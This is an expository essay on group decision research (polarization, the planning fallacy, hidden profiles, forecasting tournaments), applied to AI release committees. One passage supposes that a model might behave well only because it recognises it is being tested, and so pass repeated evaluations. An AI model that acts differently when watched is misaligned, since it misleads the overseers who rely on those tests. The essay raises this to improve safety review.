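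A better-known experiment, reported in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007), brought together 63 citizens from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. In groups drawn from their own city, they discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), by the same researchers, reported that opinions became more extreme and more alike even when people gave them anonymously, so the participants were not just changing what they said in front of their neighbours.

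These results don't show that anyone became less accurate, because there is no correct rating of de Gaulle and an opinion on civil unions isn't a forecast. A release committee, by contrast, has to estimate how likely harm is, and whether a shift in that estimate is a mistake depends partly on what caused it.

### Why groups shift

According to persuasive-arguments theory, people lean toward a view because most of the arguments they know support it. Suppose five committee members all know the same reason to think a model is safe and the same reason to think it is dangerous, and each also knows one reason for safety that the others don't. Before the meeting, each member knows two reasons for safety and one for danger. After everyone has spoken, each knows six reasons for safety and still only one for danger, so the group becomes more confident even though nobody was pressured.

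Discussions do tend to be one-sided in this way. In Myers and Bishop's 1971 experiment, 76% of the arguments favoured the side that most people had preferred at the start, and groups whose discussions were more one-sided shifted further. Hinsz and Davis found in *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts* (1984) that both the number of arguments and their persuasiveness affected the shift.

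Social comparison theory assumes that people want to look good by their group's standards. Before the discussion, each member guesses where the others stand and takes a position further in the direction the group admires. Members who then learn that others have gone as far or further move to catch up, even if they hear no new argument. The group would shift towards release at a company that admires boldness and away from it at one that admires caution.

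The two theories make different predictions about a group that contains two opposed camps. The camps should move apart if people compare themselves mainly with their own side, but closer together if people respond to arguments, because each camp hears the other's case. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reported two experiments on such groups with 455 undergraduates. The camps moved much closer together, and the ordinary polarization in the same groups was small by comparison.

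Burnstein and Vinokur argued, in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, that arguments alone could explain polarization. Their critics Sanders and Baron thought that social comparison supplied the motive to shift and that arguments made the shift easier. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review of the experiments concluded that both processes operate, with arguments generally having the larger effect. A secret ballot therefore addresses only part of the problem, because it relieves members of the need to keep up appearances but doesn't change which arguments they have heard.

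Some shifts follow the balance of available arguments more than the group's first preference. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) studied over 500 mock juries with more than 3,000 citizens. Juries' dollar awards were systematically higher than what their median member had favoured beforehand. The researchers attributed this to a "rhetorical asymmetry" that made it easier to argue for a higher award than for a lower one. Nobody has measured which side has this advantage in a release meeting. Supporters of a launch can usually point to test results and a date, while opponents often have to describe something that has not happened yet. But if opponents describe a disaster vividly, supporters may find it hard to counter with a percentage.

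### When a shift is a mistake

Suppose five reviewers each start from even odds that a model is safe, look at some evidence and become 70% confident. Their combined confidence should depend on how much their evidence overlaps.

A probability of 70% is the same as odds of 7 to 3, so each reviewer's evidence has multiplied the odds of safety by 7/3. Say first that the evidence is independent, meaning that once it is known whether the model is safe, one reviewer's findings do not help to predict another's. The reviewers can then multiply all five factors together:

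(7/3)⁵ ≈ 69.2, which is a probability of 69.2/70.2, or about 98.6%.

Now suppose that all five read the same report and understood it correctly. There is only one piece of evidence, so the odds rise by 7/3 once and the pooled answer stays at 70%. (Five readers may catch misreadings that one would miss, but that makes them surer of what the report shows, not of the model.)

If the reviewers' evidence is independent, the group should therefore move from 70% to 98.6%, and staying at 70% would ignore evidence. If they all rely on the same report, any increase comes from counting that report more than once. Most real committees fall between these two cases. If the shared report contributes a factor of 2 to the odds and each reviewer's own checks contribute a factor of 7/6, each reviewer alone is still at 70%, but the pooled odds for all five are 2 × (7/6)⁵, or a probability of about 81%.

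People can also double-count a starting assumption. If all five begin at 90% because the company's earlier models caused no disaster, and they learn nothing new, they should stay at 90%. Treating their five opinions as independent evidence would raise their confidence above 99.99%.

Members of a release committee mostly rely on the same evidence. The members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for instance, work from the same staff reports. If five of them each cite Astra's 34 serious flags in simulated coding tasks, the group still has evidence from only one simulation. Separate tests can also provide overlapping evidence if they share a weakness. A model that behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested could pass ten tests for that reason, and the tenth pass would add very little evidence of safety.

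Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often members of a group spoke about an issue and how often they heard others speak about it. Repeatedly stating a view made people's attitudes more extreme, especially in groups whose members repeated one another's arguments. The study measured attitudes rather than probabilities, and people who restate a view may also think of better reasons for it, so this is not a direct test of double counting. But it is a good reason to be suspicious when confidence grows without any new facts.

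A shift can also go wrong without double counting if reviewers withhold evidence. Suppose the five reviewers each run an independent test. Three results favour safety, each multiplying the odds by 7/3, and two point equally strongly the other way. Pooling all five results should give a 70% probability of safety. But if the two reviewers with bad results notice the meeting leaning towards safety and keep quiet, everyone else hears three good results and reasonably arrives at about 93%. Each listener has counted each new result only once, but has mistaken what people chose to mention for everything they knew.

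### How a slim majority becomes a large one

A release decision is often yes or no, even though the risk is a matter of degree. In *The Crowd Classification Problem*, Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021) tested how people's answers to yes-or-no questions change when they see how others voted. The researchers paid participants, in groups of 20, for accurate answers to factual questions, such as whether more or less than 60% of Americans think science and technology improve our lives. Participants answered, saw the others' answers and then answered again.

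Of the 60 groups, 33 began with a correct majority, 26 began with a wrong majority, and one was evenly split. On average, the share of correct answers rose by 9.3 percentage points in groups that began with a correct majority and fell by 6.3 points in groups that began with a wrong one. Of the 26 groups that began with a wrong majority, 17 got worse and only four improved. In one of them, a wrong majority of 53%, which might have depended on a single voter, grew to 74%.

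Participants who were wrong changed their answers more often than those who were right (21% against 13%). When people exchange numerical estimates, that pattern tends to pull the average towards the truth. It did not correct the votes, because people rarely abandon an answer that most others share, so nearly all those who switch come from the minority.

Exchanging numerical estimates before the vote may not prevent this. For example, a committee might agree to release a model if the chance of a serious incident is below 10%. If its five members put the chance at 2%, 4%, 6%, 12% and 21%, they would vote three to two for release. If discussion then moves each member three-quarters of the way towards the average of 9%, the estimates become 7.25%, 7.75%, 8.25%, 9.75% and 12%, and the vote becomes four to one. The larger majority makes the decision look much safer, although the average estimate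 hasn't changed and nobody has learned anything about the model.

The exception depends on how worried the minority is. If the most worried member had said 41% instead of 21%, the average would be 13%, and the majority for release would eventually disappear as members converged on that average. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith derived the general rule that, if the group converges, the majority grows unless the decision threshold lies between the members' initial median and the value they converge on. A show of hands doesn't record how worried each member is, since a member at 41% and a member at 12% each cast one vote against.

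A group's vote can even move toward the wrong answer while its average estimate becomes more accurate. In one group from an earlier experiment, people estimated the calories in a meal that contained 729. After they saw one another's figures, the average estimate improved from 435 to 466. But the share of estimates below 600 rose from 74% to 84%, so a vote on whether the meal had fewer than 600 calories would have shown a larger majority for the wrong answer.

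In the new experiment, participants saw only votes and could not explain their reasoning. A safety expert who can demonstrate a way around a safeguard has a much better chance of winning over a majority than someone who can only vote no. Becker and colleagues accept that a minority with a good argument sometimes wins, but they expect this to be rare, partly because studies of juries also find that the initial majority usually prevails. Their rule correctly predicted about 76% of the outcomes they checked from an experiment where people could chat freely. They advise groups that must vote to vote independently, and other groups to discuss the underlying number instead of the verdict.

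Free conversation also gives extra weight to whoever talks most. In *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020), Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát had 100 groups of 20 estimate a number, chat for three minutes and estimate again. A group's average was more likely to improve when the most talkative member's first estimate was on the same side of it as the correct answer, but talkative people were hardly more accurate than quiet ones. A group could therefore follow its most talkative member instead of its majority, so this process differs from group polarization. In a release meeting, the person who talks most is often the one presenting the project.

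### Committees that lean towards release and committees that lean against it

A committee that starts out thinking a model is probably safe is likely to end its discussion more confident and closer to unanimous, whether or not the model is safe. Polarization amplifies members' initial leanings, and people invested in the model are likely to lean towards release. If members have all read the same documents, they have no good reason to become more confident unless a new fact comes up in the meeting. The chair can therefore ask what new facts the discussion produced.

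Asking members whether the discussion swayed them is a weaker check. Keating, Van Boven and Judd (2016), in *Partisan underestimation of the polarizing influence of group discussion*, argued that people underestimate how much a short conversation with like-minded others changes their own attitudes.

Discussion should also make a committee that leans against release more confident, and the committee may then hold back a safe model or ask for unnecessary tests. The evidence for this is somewhat weaker, because the cautious groups shifted so little in the 1971 dilemmas. Needless caution usually does less harm than releasing an unsafe model, but a committee that is regularly too cautious will give executives a reason to stop listening to it.

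The early experiments used scales with a clear midpoint between agreement and disagreement, but it isn't always obvious which way a committee leans. Suppose a committee puts the chance of severe harm at 3%, and its limit is 1%. Discussion might lower the estimate towards zero, because the members all think harm is unlikely, or raise it, because they also all think the model is too dangerous to release. The experiments do not show which would happen, and the answer could depend on whether the chair opens by asking "is it safe?" or "is it safe enough?"

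The experiments with opposed camps suggest that the two sides of an evenly divided committee will move closer together if both make their case. This is a reason to include people who disagree at the start, though the middle position isn't necessarily the right one.

Most of these experiments used students or strangers who talked briefly about something they had no power over. Shifts may be smaller in established groups that know their subject well, as a safety committee should. But committee members also have careers at the company and will keep working together, so they have more reason than the students did to match one another's views. Much of what they decide also goes to the chief executive as a recommendation, and a chief executive who hears only that the committee was unanimous cannot tell whether its members agreed from the start or were initially divided three to two.

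## Whether discussion makes forecasts more optimistic or less accurate

A committee that grows more certain as it talks may still be right, so researchers have to compare groups' specific predictions with outcomes to find out whether discussion makes forecasts worse. Most studies that did this with real projects concern time and effort, such as when a team will finish or how many hours a piece of software will take. Those forecasts resemble a launch forecast in that the people making them often hope for a particular answer. Discussion made some groups more optimistic and less accurate, but it made others less optimistic and more accurate.

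### Groups forecasting their own work

People tend to finish projects later than they expect, even when they know that similar projects ran late. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. In *Exploring the "planning fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked students to predict when they would hand in their theses. The students took about 55 days on average, 22 days longer than predicted. Even the dates they gave for the case in which everything went as badly as possible were a week too early on average.

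Discussing a project can make forecasts of its completion time more optimistic, even though a colleague can point out an obstacle that the planner has forgotten. *Collaborative planning and prediction* (Buehler, Messervey and Griffin, 2005) reports three studies of group projects, which ranged from short laboratory tasks to long real-world assignments. Participants predicted completion times individually and through discussion, and the researchers recorded the actual times. Predictions made through discussion were more optimistic than those people made alone. Group predictions were too optimistic in all three studies, and individual predictions were too optimistic in two.

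The researchers attributed the difference to discussion drawing people's attention, as they made their forecasts, to whatever would help them finish. They called this focus "planning for success". Jarrett (2005) reports in *Is your time always running out?* that participants' notes focused on things like their own skill and the apparent ability of their team-mates. Because the researchers measured this focus and did not assign it, optimism might partly have produced the positive notes, rather than the reverse. Group members may also have kept their doubts to themselves to look loyal to the project. The researchers suggested that forecasters might do better to "collect and aggregate individual forecasts, instead of engaging in group discussion".

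Groups are not always too optimistic about their own work. *The planning fallacy and group predictions*, a master's thesis by Messervey (2002), compared groups that talked before predicting with groups that thought in silence. In the first study, participants overestimated how long they would need to complete a puzzle together, perhaps because they had never done anything like it. In the second, Messervey told participants how long earlier groups had taken and offered them money to finish quickly. These participants underestimated the time, and those who had talked were more optimistic. A third study found the same with a take-home assignment that participants also had an incentive to finish.

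Messervey's second study introduced both the money and the information about earlier groups, so it can't show which of them turned pessimism into optimism. Release committees may be judging a danger that nobody has experience of, like the people in the first puzzle study, but they also have a reason to hope for a particular answer, like the people in the second.

Greater optimism does not always mean lower accuracy. Gharbi (2018), in *Rational enough to know better, confident enough to ignore anyway*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, asked 23 pairs of students to predict how long they would take to fold four origami figures and to build a tower from spaghetti and marshmallows. The average times, in minutes, were as follows:

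| Task | Individual estimate | Estimate after discussion | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origami | 8.96 | 7.96 | 13.23 |
| Tower | 12.02 | 10.65 | 8.65 |

Discussion lowered the average estimate on both tasks. For the origami, which the students had underestimated, this increased the average error from 4.3 minutes to 5.3, although the shift was small enough to be due to chance. For the tower, which they had overestimated, it reduced the average error from 3.4 minutes to 2.0. A meeting that makes everyone more hopeful can therefore improve the forecasts of a team that started out too worried. Gharbi's thesis is weak evidence about how often discussion raises optimism, because there were so few pairs and they were not paid for good estimates.

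Sanna, Chang and colleagues (2005), in *The Hourglass Is Half Full or Half Empty*, found that the wording of a deadline also affects forecasts. Groups that thought of themselves as having little time left underestimated how long a task would take by less than groups that thought they had plenty, although the real deadline was the same. From the last of their three studies, the researchers concluded that the effect depended on how easily thoughts of success came to mind, not on their content. If this carries over to safety forecasts, a polished launch presentation could make a committee too optimistic just by making a good outcome easy to imagine, even if every statement in it were accurate.

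A team that announces an early finishing date may work harder to meet it, so its optimism can partly come true. This limits the comparison with release decisions, because forecasting that a model is safe does not make it safer and may lead people to watch it less closely.

### Software professionals estimating a project

The best-known contrary result comes from people whose jobs include forecasting. *Effort and Schedule Estimation of Software Development Projects* (Moløkken-Østvold, 2004) describes an experiment that Moløkken-Østvold and Magne Jørgensen ran at a Norwegian web-development company. Twenty professionals each estimated how much work a software project would take. They then formed five groups of four, and each group discussed the project and agreed on an estimate. The groups' estimates were less optimistic than the individual ones, and closer than the individual average to the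 effort the project had actually required.

The groups had good reason to raise their figures. In a separate survey of the Norwegian software industry, Moløkken-Østvold found that 76% of projects took more effort than planned, and that the average overrun was 41%. But all five groups estimated the same project at one company. If that project overran, as most do, anything that pushed the estimates upward would have made them look more accurate, including caution in front of colleagues. The experiment shows that discussion can reduce optimism among professionals, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they would also have corrected an estimate that was too high.

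Several differences between the studies might explain why the software groups became less optimistic while the student groups became more so. One is that Buehler's students were forecasting their own projects, so predicting a late finish partly meant criticizing the people in the room. The software professionals were making estimates as an exercise, and a high figure didn't commit anyone to anything. A release committee is usually in the students' position, because giving a high estimate of risk implies criticism of the colleagues who built the safeguards.

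Incentives also differed, because the software company let its employees count the experiment as normal billable hours, so they had nothing to gain from a low number. Moløkken-Østvold studied estimates of the most likely effort because they are under the least pressure. Software companies also use the word "estimate" for a plan that managers make deliberately tight to encourage efficiency, a budget with a margin for risk, and a bid meant to win the client. The same confusion can arise over a risk estimate, which one committee member may offer as a best guess and another as the figure the company can defend in public. The chair can remove some of the pressure by saying which one is wanted.

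Expertise is a less convincing explanation. In the same company, project managers and developers were significantly more optimistic about the effort required, and less realistic, than sales managers and user analysts. Knowing how to build something evidently didn't keep people from underestimating the work. Mixing the roles doesn't fully explain the groups' success either, since the groups were more accurate than the average of the individual estimates, which already included the more cautious roles. The discussion itself must have helped, and the researchers suggested as one possible reason that the groups had identified more of the activities the project required.

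### Planning for success and listing what must be done

That suggestion could account for much of the conflict. The effort a project needs is the sum of the effort for each task, so someone who forgets a task will underestimate the total. Suppose a project consists of 14 tasks of 20 hours each, and each of four engineers remembers only ten. Alone, each would estimate 200 hours. If they remember all 14 between them, combining their lists raises the estimate to the correct 280.

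Now suppose the same four people discuss why the project will go well. One has used the software before, another knows the client and a third has a free month. Each reason makes an early finish seem more likely, so they lower their estimate of how long the project will take. In both meetings, people share true facts that the others did not know, but the forecast moves in opposite directions because the group lists what must be done in the first and reasons for success in the second.

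Newer experiments support listing the parts of a problem, though they used questions in which nobody had a stake. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano Charreau and colleagues, 2026) describes online discussions in which groups of four estimated quantities such as the number of steps inside the Obelisk of Buenos Aires. Some groups compared and combined their first guesses, while others broke the problem into parts. One of these reasoned that the Obelisk was like a building of about 20 floors, argued over whether a floor has 10 steps or 15, and settled on 250 steps (the correct number is 206).

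In their first study, with 125 groups, those that relied more on breaking down the problem made smaller errors, but the correlation was weak (−0.20). The researchers then randomly assigned 60 groups either to break the problem down or to combine their members' guesses. The groups that broke it down were more accurate by a fairly small margin, and their final answers beat 73% of their members' first guesses, compared with 63% for the other groups. A third experiment, with 160 people, found that breaking the problem down reduced error more when people did it together than when they did it alone. In *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*, an approving commentary on an earlier version of the paper, Stafford pointed out that 30 groups per method was too few for a well-powered experiment. The result of the randomized experiment was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04).

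Planning in reverse can also bring forgotten parts to mind. In *Backward planning*, Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) had people plan from the finished project back to the present. Their predictions of completion time became longer and less biased, possibly because the method drew attention to obstacles. In an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Buehler also recommended looking at how similar projects turned out, which has improved forecasts for large construction projects. An AI company can do this for common problems such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), but it has no past catastrophes to consult.

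Breaking a problem down carries a risk for safety forecasts that it doesn't have for estimates of effort. Adding a task to a work plan can only raise the total, but a probability of harm can go either way. Suppose that a criminal would need to complete four steps to cause serious damage with a model, and the committee gives each step a 50% chance. Multiplying them gives

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 6%.

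A member who thinks of a fifth step will lower the figure to 3%. This looks like careful analysis, but the multiplication treats the steps as unrelated. Someone skilled enough to complete the first step is probably better than average at the others. If each later step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the four-step figure becomes

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 26%.

Listing more routes to harm raises the estimated risk, whereas adding steps to a single route lowers it. If three independent routes each have a 6.25% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9375³, or about 18%. An invested team that spends its meeting adding steps to one route can become more confident in safety while appearing thorough. Asking for more routes before anyone estimates the steps would be closer to what the software groups did when they listed activities. OpenAI staff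 already list routes to severe harm in the Safeguards Report.

### Errors that discussion can correct

When people have no reason to prefer one answer, talking usually helps them estimate quantities. In *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014), participants estimated quantities such as the height of the tallest building, discussed some of these quantities online and then estimated again alone. The discussion made their answers more accurate and more alike. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also found that groups were more accurate than the average of their members' first guesses, with a typical error of 0.72 on a standardised scale, compared with 1.18 for the average.

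A group can often recognise a wild guess when its members' errors differ widely, as they do when people estimate the height of a building. Members of an invested team tend to make the same mistake, which is harder for them to recognise. The group's accuracy also depends on how it settles disagreements. Suppose that each of five members independently has a 70% chance of overlooking a danger. A group that follows its majority will overlook the danger about 84% of the time, which is worse than one member deciding alone. If any member who sees the danger can convince the others, the group will overlook it only when all five do, about 17% of the time.

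A jailbreak that works in front of the committee can produce the second kind of meeting, but someone who only suspects that the model recognised a test will usually have to win over a majority. Both figures are also correct only if members' errors are independent, which is unlikely when everyone relies on the same tests.

In *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads* (2018), Minson, Mueller and Larrick examined when pairs benefit from talking. When the possible answers covered a very wide range, pairs who made separate estimates and then discussed them were more accurate than the average of those estimates, because discussion helped them catch enormous errors. When the range had natural limits, as percentages do, these pairs did about as well as averaging. Pairs who talked without first making their own estimates did much worse on both kinds of question, because they considered too narrow a range of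 answers.

Most probabilities in a release meeting look like the limited kind, so an hour of discussion may not improve on the average of the members' separate forecasts. Discussion can help with very small probabilities. One in 1,000 and one in a million are both close to zero on a percentage scale, but the second is a thousand times smaller, and a colleague can catch an error of that size by asking what the figure is based on. The strongest practical result is that talking before members make their own forecasts does harm, whether or not anyone is invested. A committee can avoid this in five minutes by having each member write down a number before the discussion.

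### Confidence without accuracy

Discussion can also make people surer of an answer without changing the answer. In two of the studies in Heath and Gonzalez's 1995 paper, *Interaction with Others Increases Decision Confidence but Not Decision Quality*, people predicted the results of sports matches, talked to others and then made a final prediction alone. After talking, they were more confident but no more accurate, and no better at knowing which of their predictions to trust.

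Heath and Gonzalez doubted that people in such conversations were mainly collecting information, because participants who met only disagreement often kept their choice. They proposed instead that having to explain a choice makes a person surer of it. To test this, they asked people to build a case for their position without talking to anyone, and confidence rose then too. The result fits the debaters who came to believe their assigned side, and it suggests that cancelling the meeting would not solve the problem.

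Raising confidence without improving accuracy makes probability forecasts worse, even though it doesn't change how often yes-or-no predictions are right. Suppose a committee's verdicts of "safe" are right 70% of the time. If it gives each verdict a probability of 70%, its expected Brier score is 0.21. If discussion raises the stated probability to 85% while the verdicts stay the same, the score worsens to 0.2325. The chief executive, who has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, will also believe that the risk is 15% when it is 30%.

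Groups can gain accuracy and still become too confident. In *Accuracy and confidence in group judgment* (1989), Janet Sniezek and Rebecca Henry found that groups estimated uncertain quantities more accurately than their average member did. Sniezek's 1992 review, *Groups under uncertainty*, describes how groups also tend to be more confident than individuals. The added confidence is a poor guide to how much accuracy they have gained, so an executive can't infer from a committee's certainty that its discussion went well.

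These sports fans and students mostly had little at stake. In *Social Exchange of Motivated Beliefs* (2022), Oprea and Yuksel studied people's beliefs about how well they did on an intelligence test, where nearly everyone wants to have done well. Participants estimated how likely it was that they had done better than most, then shared their estimates with a partner. Sharing made the estimates more biased, because participants gave more weight to a partner's estimate when it supported a flattering view of themselves.

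This is probably the closest laboratory parallel to an invested team, although the participants exchanged numbers without arguments and were judging themselves rather than a product. Staff who are proud of their company's reputation for safety would also find a colleague's good opinion of the safeguards easier to accept than a bad one. If so, even an honest exchange of estimates could make a committee more optimistic, and the committee would need some evidence that cannot be influenced by its members' pride.

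### Forecasting teams and long debates

The best evidence that teams can forecast well comes from the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers predicted geopolitical events for a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. The project's organisers randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in online teams. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers et al., 2014) reported that the teams were more accurate. Tetlock and Gardner put the first-year difference at 23% in *Superforecasting* (2015).

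The teams did not show the overconfidence that Heath and Gonzalez had found. Moore and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed three years of forecasts and found that confidence roughly matched accuracy, with only about 3% overconfidence overall. As new information came in, confidence and accuracy rose at about the same rate.

Several features of the tournament probably helped, and a typical release meeting has few of them:

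- Forecasters had no part in the events they predicted, so a bad outcome was not their failure.
- Each member recorded a personal probability and could change it at any time, so teams did not have to agree on an answer.
- Questions settled within months, and forecasters saw their Brier scores.
- The organisers gave teams advice on working together, including a warning about groupthink and encouragement to question one another closely.

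Forecasters were randomly assigned either to this whole package or to working alone, so the 23% can't be credited to discussion by itself. An AI company could copy most of the package for forecasts of small, frequent events, but it would have to bring in people from elsewhere to match the forecasters' distance from the outcome.

Discussion seems to do little to change even skilled forecasters' minds about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity's survival, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 169 participants. About half were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments, and the rest were mostly experts on particular risks. They forecast alone, then discussed their reasons in teams over several months, with rewards for persuasive arguments. The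 two groups' forecasts barely moved closer together. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

The institute tried again with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, who spent eight weeks on the disagreement. According to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' stayed close to 0.1%. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, so the estimates might have moved so little because of stubbornness on either side or sound judgment on one. The result suggests that an afternoon's meeting is unlikely to resolve a real disagreement about catastrophic risk. If a committee starts the day divided and ends it unanimous, its members have probably changed what they are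 willing to say more than what they believe.

In 2025 the institute reported that superforecasters in the tournament had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by that year, while experts had given 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. Both groups had discussed their forecasts at length and neither was trying to launch a product, yet they badly underestimated what AI would soon be able to do. A release committee that makes the same mistake about its own model will underestimate the danger, even if none of its members has a stake in the launch.

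## When the warning signs are spread across the room

A committee can underestimate a danger when each member holds a different piece of the evidence for it. Suppose four reviewers are deciding whether to release a model. All four know the same three reassuring test results, and each knows one warning sign that the others haven't seen. Each reviewer sees three reasons for release and one against, but together they hold three for and four against.

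Psychologists call this a hidden profile, in which the facts each member holds favour one option but all the facts together favour another. Here the three test results are shared information, because every member had them before the discussion, and the warning signs are unshared, because only one member knew of each.

Suppose the reviewers begin with even odds that the model is safe, each reassuring result independently doubles those odds, and each warning sign halves them. A reviewer working alone reaches odds of 4 to 1, or 80% confidence that the model is safe. All seven facts together give odds of 1 to 2, or 33%. The reviewers have to tell one another the facts to discover the mistake, because all four would vote for release and their private estimates would average 80%.

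In group polarization, the reasons that only one member knows mostly support the group's existing view. In a hidden profile they oppose it, so a full exchange should change the committee's mind, but in practice it rarely does.

### Groups that had the answer between them

In the standard experiment, from *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), groups of four students chose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, and candidates B and C had four each. Each candidate also had four bad points, and the remaining details were neutral.

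In some groups every member read everything, while in others the researchers divided the facts among the members. In one version, each member saw all four of A's bad points but only two of its eight good ones, and all four of B's good points but only one of its bad ones. Together, the members still had the complete descriptions, and the researchers had told them that their colleagues might know things they did not.

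Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with divided facts. Where the facts favoured B at first, discussion even moved people the wrong way, raising support for B from 61% to 75% and lowering support for A from 25% to 20%. Afterwards, members of the groups with divided facts remembered more of the winner's good points than before, although most had known them from the start. They remembered hardly any more of its bad points, which their colleagues could have told them. The seven groups with divided facts that chose A each happened to include at least two people who had preferred it before the discussion.

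Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 hidden-profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. As summarized in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, groups whose information was divided among members were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had all the information. If that figure compares odds, as is common in meta-analyses, about two-thirds of groups with divided information would fail a task that 80% of fully informed groups solve.

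An earlier meta-analysis, Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch's *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (2009), combined 23 studies of 901 groups and found a correlation of 0.69 between whether members already shared a fact and how much they discussed it. A correlation of zero would have meant that shared and unshared facts got equal time. The correlation was 0.86 in the four studies whose tasks, like most release decisions, had no demonstrably right answer. Teams also exchanged less information when their members had different backgrounds and when fewer of them could have reached the right decision alone. A committee drawn from across a company, like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, may find it hardest to pool what its members know, even though it has the most to gain from doing so.

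Groups can choose badly even when no member has a stake in the wrong answer. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment that gave group members the same goals and paid them for good choices, yet most groups still chose the inferior option. Seniority doesn't seem to prevent the problem either. In *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality*, Abele, Stasser and Vaughan-Parsons studied high-level executives who looked up their own information about job candidates, so some facts became common knowledge and others did not. The executives mentioned common facts more than facts that only one of them had found, although the reasons seemed to differ from those in laboratory groups.

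The laboratory studies probably exaggerate the failure, because Stasser and Titus took back the written descriptions before the discussion and the students had to rely on memory. A release committee can bring its documents. But those documents may also create the hidden profile, because everyone on the committee reads the launch summary, while only the person who ran a recent test may know that it gave an odd result.

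### Why a warning may never come up

Shared facts have an advantage even if nobody is biased. Suppose each reviewer has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A warning sign that one reviewer knows then has a 30% chance of coming up. For a test result that all four know, the chance is

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%.

On average, 2.3 of the three reassuring results will come up in the meeting, but only 1.2 of the four warning signs. The chance that all four warnings come up is below 1%. If four more people join who know only the reassuring results, the chance of each of those results coming up rises to 94%, while the chance for each warning stays at 30%. Inviting more people to a release meeting therefore helps only if they bring new information.

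Reviewers' preferences also affect which facts they mention. Stasser and Titus argued that people more easily remember facts that support their preference and feel that others expect them to argue for it. A reviewer who leans towards release may therefore leave out her one warning sign without meaning to hide anything. Some groups hardly examine the facts and instead negotiate between the preferences that members arrived with. In a hidden profile, almost nobody arrives preferring the best option, so hardly anyone argues for it.

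Shared facts also seem more accurate and relevant than facts only one person knows, because colleagues can confirm a shared fact when someone mentions it.

These silences affect decisions. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of a group's decision depended on how much unshared information it discussed, and not on how much time it spent on what everyone already knew.

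### Why a warning may not count when it does come up

Sharing every fact does not guarantee that a committee will reach the right decision. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) gave participants some facts about job candidates, then the transcript of an invented discussion in which a group exchanged every available fact. Most participants whose first set of facts had been misleading still failed to identify the best candidate. They judged facts that contradicted their first preference to be of lower quality than facts that supported it, which helped explain why they kept to that preference.

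Transcripts are hard to read, so the failure might have come from the format. *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* (Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2010) replaced the transcript with three plain lists of facts about three applicants for a professorship. Some students read one list, wrote down which applicant they preferred and then read the other two. Only 25% of them chose the best applicant. Others received all three lists at once and made a single decision, and 78% of them chose correctly.

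The first condition had only 16 students and the second had 18. The experimenters also labelled the first list as the student's own information, which may have made it seem more trustworthy. Still, the gap is large, and group discussion could not have caused it because no discussion took place.

Faulmüller and her colleagues used these figures to estimate how well a group would do if its members exchanged everything they knew. If each member has a 25% chance of recognising the best applicant, a group of three that follows its majority will choose correctly about 16% of the time. Even if any member who sees the answer can always convince the others, the group will choose correctly only 58% of the time. Of the 15 real groups of three in the same experiment, only one chose correctly.

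People who discount a fact in this way aren't necessarily dishonest. They inspect a fact more closely when it contradicts what they believe, and closer inspection finds more faults. An engineer who hears of one bad result after months of clean ones will ask how many runs there were, how the tester worded the prompt and whether anyone has reproduced it. Those are good questions, but probably nobody asked them about the clean results.

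Holding on to a first opinion isn't always a mistake. The experimenters chose a first set of facts that would mislead people, but a reviewer who has followed a model for six months may have good reason to doubt one strange result.

### Remedies for each failure

Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, distinguish between how a group discusses facts and how its members process them. A remedy can improve the discussion without improving the decision. Nicholson, Hopthrow and Randsley de Moura (2021), in *Gender, Hidden Profiles and the Individual Preference Effect*, report that groups trained in decision-making shared more information but decided no better. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Information sampling and group decision making*, had groups follow an advocacy procedure designed to stop them from settling on a favourite too early. The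 groups discussed more facts of both kinds, but according to Faulmüller and colleagues their decisions did not improve.

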